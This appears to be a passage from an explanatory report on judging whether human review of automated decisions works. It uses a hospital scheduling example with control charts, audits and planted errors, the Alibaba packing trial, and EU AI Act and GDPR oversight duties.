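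The hospital should collect all five measures for a baseline period before it changes the software or the staffing. A year is a sensible length because it covers the busy and quiet seasons. The definition of an override and the denominator have to stay the same throughout. If the hospital doesn't plant errors during the baseline, it can't measure the catch rate for that period later. It can still audit the old unchanged assignments if it kept their inputs.

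### An owner and a review date

Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight has to be assigned explicitly, often in several layers. Operators correct single decisions, developers look for patterns and change the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. In their scheme, a compliance officer may also monitor what operators and developers tell each other. At the hospital, developers could easily miss the problem with the shared device if a coordinator writes the reason in the log and no engineer reads it.

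One named person should own the monitoring. The owner needs the authority to order an audit, delay a software release and change the workload at the desk. Anyone who builds the software, works at the desk or has a bonus that depends on fewer overrides is a poor choice. The owner also checks whether each request to correct the software led to a correction.

Staff should hold reviews every quarter, and also a few weeks after any new software version, screen, roster or type of operation is introduced. A review schedule has little effect if missing a review has no consequence. Kang and colleagues would suspend an agent's authority to act automatically whenever staff fail to rehearse undoing its actions within the allowed time, and restore it only after a successful retest. A milder rule would suit the hospital: nobody may give the scheduler new types of operation until the latest test results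 are in.

### A control chart for the override rate

A control chart is a graph of a measure over time, with limits that show how far it would normally stray by chance. Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s for American factories. For a rate *r* with *n* decisions in each period, the usual limits are

*r* ± 3 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

With *r* at 4.72% and *n* at 10,000, the limits are about 4.1% and 5.4%. The next table shows the points on the hospital's chart, assuming the four baseline quarters averaged 472 overrides.

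| Quarter | Overrides | Override rate | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455 | 4.55% | Yes |
| 2 | 490 | 4.90% | Yes |
| 3 | 471 | 4.71% | Yes |
| 4 (starting quarter) | 472 | 4.72% | Yes |
| 5 | 461 | 4.61% | Yes |
| 6 | 430 | 4.30% | Yes |
| 7 | 344 | 3.44% | No |
| 8 (a year later) | 268 | 2.68% | No |

The fall to 2.68% is a real change, and the chart would have shown it one quarter earlier. Neither the chart nor the override rate itself shows the cause.

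A chart for one person is much less sensitive. If 20 coordinators each handle 500 assignments a quarter, the limits for each of them are about 1.9% and 7.6%. A coordinator who changes 13 of her 500 assignments (2.6%) is inside these limits, and she would have to change nine or fewer to count as unusually low. With 20 such charts, the chance that at least one coordinator falls outside the limits by luck alone during a year is about one in five. The owner should treat a point outside the limits as a reason to look at the cases, never as a finding against the coordinator.

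The formula assumes that overrides are independent, but moving one patient often means moving others. If every objection produced three overrides, the hospital's limits would widen to about 3.6% and 5.8%. Quarters 7 and 8 would still fall outside them. A smaller drop might fall within them, which is one reason to log linked changes.

A slow decline is easy to miss if the hospital compares each quarter only with the one before. If overrides fall by 5% a quarter, they go from 472 to about 268 in 11 quarters, but no single drop is large enough to stand out. The hospital would see the decline in the third quarter if it compared each quarter with the original limits. The owner should therefore keep the baseline fixed until audits and planted errors have explained the change.

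The same kind of chart works for planted errors, but with 40 a quarter it reveals only large changes. Around a catch rate of 70%, the limits are 48% and 92%, so a drop to 25% would fall outside them but a drop to 55% would not. If the hospital pools four quarters, the limits narrow to 59% and 81%, and a year at 55% would fall outside them.

### Are there healthy override rates?

If a manager used a simpler rule, such as treating any override rate between 2% and 6% as healthy, the hospital would pass in quarter 8 whether its coordinators were missing 30 errors or 300.

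Studies that measured both how often people override and how well they do it don't support a universal range for override rates. Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and 12% of the kidney overrides. The bail judges who improved on their program overrode it about as often as those who made matters worse. Normal rates also vary by field, from under 1% for the Polish clerks to more than half for prescribing doctors. Kang and colleagues describe their pass marks as defaults that each operator can change, "not universal constants".

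An organisation that knows its error rate *p* from audits can calculate a minimum override rate. Operators who catch a share *h* of errors must override at least *p* × *h* of all decisions. If 4% of the hospital's assignments are wrong and it wants coordinators to catch 70% of them, the override rate must be at least 2.8%, so 2.68% would be too low however good the individual overrides were. If only 1% of assignments are wrong, the minimum is 0.7%.

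Reaching the minimum does not show that staff are correcting the wrong assignments, because needless overrides count towards it too. The minimum also changes whenever the software does. It should not become a target for staff, because that would give them a reason to change correct assignments, just as the 1% target at naviHealth allegedly gave staff a reason to leave wrong predictions alone.

### What to do when the rate falls

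The owner can now combine the override rate with the test results. "Missed errors" in the next table means the estimate from the audit.

| What has changed | Most likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate down, catch rate steady, missed errors down | The software makes fewer errors | Record the improvement, set a new baseline and keep testing |
| Override rate down, catch rate down, missed errors up | Operators catch fewer errors | Recheck recent high-risk decisions, stop extending the automation, find the cause |
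| Override rate down, catch rate down, missed errors down | The software has improved faster than checking has declined | Keep the software and restore the checking |
| Override rate down, catch rate and missed errors steady | Operators make fewer needless changes | Report a saving in time, not a gain in safety |
| Override rate down, no test data | Unknown | Make no claim about safety; run an audit and plant errors within a month |

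In the first case, testing is still needed even though all the results are good, because the override rate is now even less informative than before. The new limits around 2.68% are about 2.2% and 3.2%. If coordinators then stopped checking properly and their catch rate fell from 70% to 25%, the override rate would drop only to 2.23%, which is still inside the limits. Missed errors would rise from 30 to 75 a quarter, and only the planted errors and the audits could reveal the increase.

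When the catch rate has fallen and missed errors have risen, patients may already be at risk. The hospital should first recheck the 450 high-risk assignments that coordinators accepted, beginning with those for operations that haven't taken place yet. This would take about 90 hours in total. Having coordinators open every future assignment would be less realistic, because at 12 minutes each it would take about 2,000 hours a quarter.

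In Wang and Rachev's model, extra checking can fail when it is most needed, because less reliable software produces more cases for human review while the review team stays the same size. Beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no way of choosing cases for review can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing forever. An organisation that reaches this point must add reviewers or give the software less to do, for example by going back to an earlier version.

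The lasting remedy depends on why operators catch fewer errors. If the overrides that require a phone call have disappeared, coordinators probably need more time. If overrides bunch just inside a permitted margin, managers should remove the target. If the drop began the day a new screen was introduced, that is a reason to bring back the old one and test again. The owner should also compare the catch rate for each type of error, since a change in the mix of planted errors can lower the overall rate even when operators are just as careful.

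If the software has improved faster than checking has declined, the hospital is safer than before but less protected if the software gets worse again. Suppose the error rate has fallen to 1% and the catch rate to 40%, so that coordinators miss 60 errors instead of 120. If a bad update returned the error rate to 4%, they would miss 240 at the same catch rate.

Without test data, managers should put off any decision that relies on the trend, such as cutting desk hours. An audit of 300 assignments and 40 planted errors will quickly distinguish the extreme cases. If the hospital kept the inputs from the starting quarter, it can audit a sample of that quarter's assignments for comparison.

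### Turning repeated overrides into rules

A recurring override is a sign that the software needs a new rule. For example, in a well-documented packing experiment in Alibaba's warehouses, the original algorithm tried to fill each box as fully as possible, and workers who overrode it typically took a larger box.

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem) distinguishes two reasons for these changes. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. For example, an order with many items or awkward shapes might fit the small box in theory but take a long time to arrange.

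They left the packing method largely unchanged but added a machine-learning model that estimated which orders workers were likely to move to a larger box. The new algorithm prescribed a larger box for those orders from the start. The trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in August and September 2018, according to *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*. Packing time fell by 4.5% for the packages the model had identified, and workers switched boxes less often.

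Less switching is weak evidence that the new algorithm was better, because workers switch less when the software suggests the box they would have chosen anyway, even if that choice is poor. The shorter packing time is better evidence, but larger boxes also use more material. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), an article from Zhang's business school, reports that the saving from fewer delays outweighs the cost of the boxes and could exceed $2.6 million a year. This saving was projected from the trial, and Alibaba had not measured it.

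Alibaba's algorithm adapted to what workers did, which made sense because a correct but slow instruction still wasted the company's time. In the hospital, it is usually better to find the fact behind the override. Suppose the coordinators give the shared device as the reason for ten of their 280 useful overrides. Before anyone writes a rule, an engineer confirms with theatre staff that there is only one device, then searches the quarter's schedule for every pair of bookings that clash over it. She finds 100 wrong assignments, including 90 that nobody changed.

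Next, the engineer replays the old quarter with the new rule to see which other assignments it would change. A rule that reserves the device for the whole morning, rather than for the length of each operation, would also move cases that never clashed. The new version can then run for a few weeks without affecting the real schedule while coordinators look for odd results. The rule also needs a written reason and a review date, because it will be wrong once the hospital buys a second device.

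This one correction would cut missed errors from 120 to 30, but the override rate would fall only from 4.72% to about 4.6%, too little to stand out on the control chart.

### Learning from operators' mistakes

As the software improves, overrides become a worse guide to what it should change. Letting it learn from the log automatically would be quicker, but it would treat every override as a correction and every unchanged assignment as approved. In the starting quarter, 192 of the 472 overrides were needless, so 41% of the corrections would be wrong. With the better software, 198 of the 268 overrides are needless, so 74% would be wrong.

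Learning from unchanged assignments is just as dangerous. The 120 missed errors, including the clashes over the shared device, would go into the training data as examples of good scheduling. Software that reproduced the coordinators' final decisions perfectly would need no overrides, but it would repeat the 120 errors and the 192 needless changes. If the harm comes from the assignments themselves, the residual risk would still be 152 hours of delay a quarter.

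The same thing could happen in court. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the program, so software that learned from all of their overrides would probably copy the weight they gave to an out-of-state address and apply it to every defendant instead of only some.

It is safer to train only on overrides that independent reviewers judged right and whose reason someone could confirm. Errors found in the audits should also go into the training data, because they show what the operators miss. The hospital should hold back some audited cases and use them only to test the new version. Otherwise it can't tell whether the software has learned to schedule better or just to agree with the coordinators.

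Where mistakes do little harm, a company can also test whether overrides are worth copying. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested human price changes in a field experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, they blocked only the changes that a metric predicted would do worse than others. A business can accept this kind of test more easily, but the test can't show how good the changes it leaves in place are.

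### What European law requires

The main European rules on human oversight mostly require that suitable people can step in. None of them sets a minimum catch rate or requires an organisation to prove that its overrides reduce harm. California's rules for self-driving cars, by contrast, specify which events companies must report.

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the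 system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short to compare one quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

A company can't avoid these duties by having a person approve each decision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 14 and 26, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices,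 it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt.

*Article 72* comes closest to requiring evidence. It obliges providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use, so they can evaluate whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. These include Article 14, so a provider needs some basis for concluding that people can still oversee its system effectively. A catch rate from planted errors would be good evidence, but the article doesn't require one, and a provider might argue that a working stop button and clear instructions are enough.

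It is less clear when Article 72 applies, because it belongs to Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in one group of regulated products. If that is right, providers of this AI must already monitor it, although the oversight requirement they would be checking comes into force two years later.

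Official detail on what to collect is still missing. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. European standards bodies are also writing technical standards, and a provider that follows the final versions will be presumed to comply. As of May 2026, only three of these standards were public drafts, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

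The hospital's scheduler may fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients but not booking operating theatres, and software that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI. Data protection law applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can usually still demand human intervention. European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that rule out token reviews. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA,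 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

For the hospital, the 6,000 of 10,000 assignments that no coordinator opened matter most here, because software alone decided them. A routine change of theatre is unlikely to affect a patient significantly in the legal sense, but a long delay to a cancer operation might.

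An organisation that relies on human review must be able to show that the review is real, because the GDPR makes it responsible for demonstrating compliance. A log of overrides helps, but a very low override rate doesn't prove that the review is real or that it isn't. In Britain, which now has its own version of Article 22, the regulator (the ICO) expects organisations to test their reviewers as well as log the decisions they change.

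The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, comes closest to judging oversight by its results. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* calls human oversight "meaningful" if it improves decisions instead of being a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It also recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were acting alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

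By that definition, the hospital's audits and planted errors, unlike its override rate, would be direct evidence of effective oversight. But the paper states that it offers no legal interpretation, so it creates no duty to collect such evidence. It is more useful as a warning about what organisations take for granted. One of its examples is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to standardise grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.
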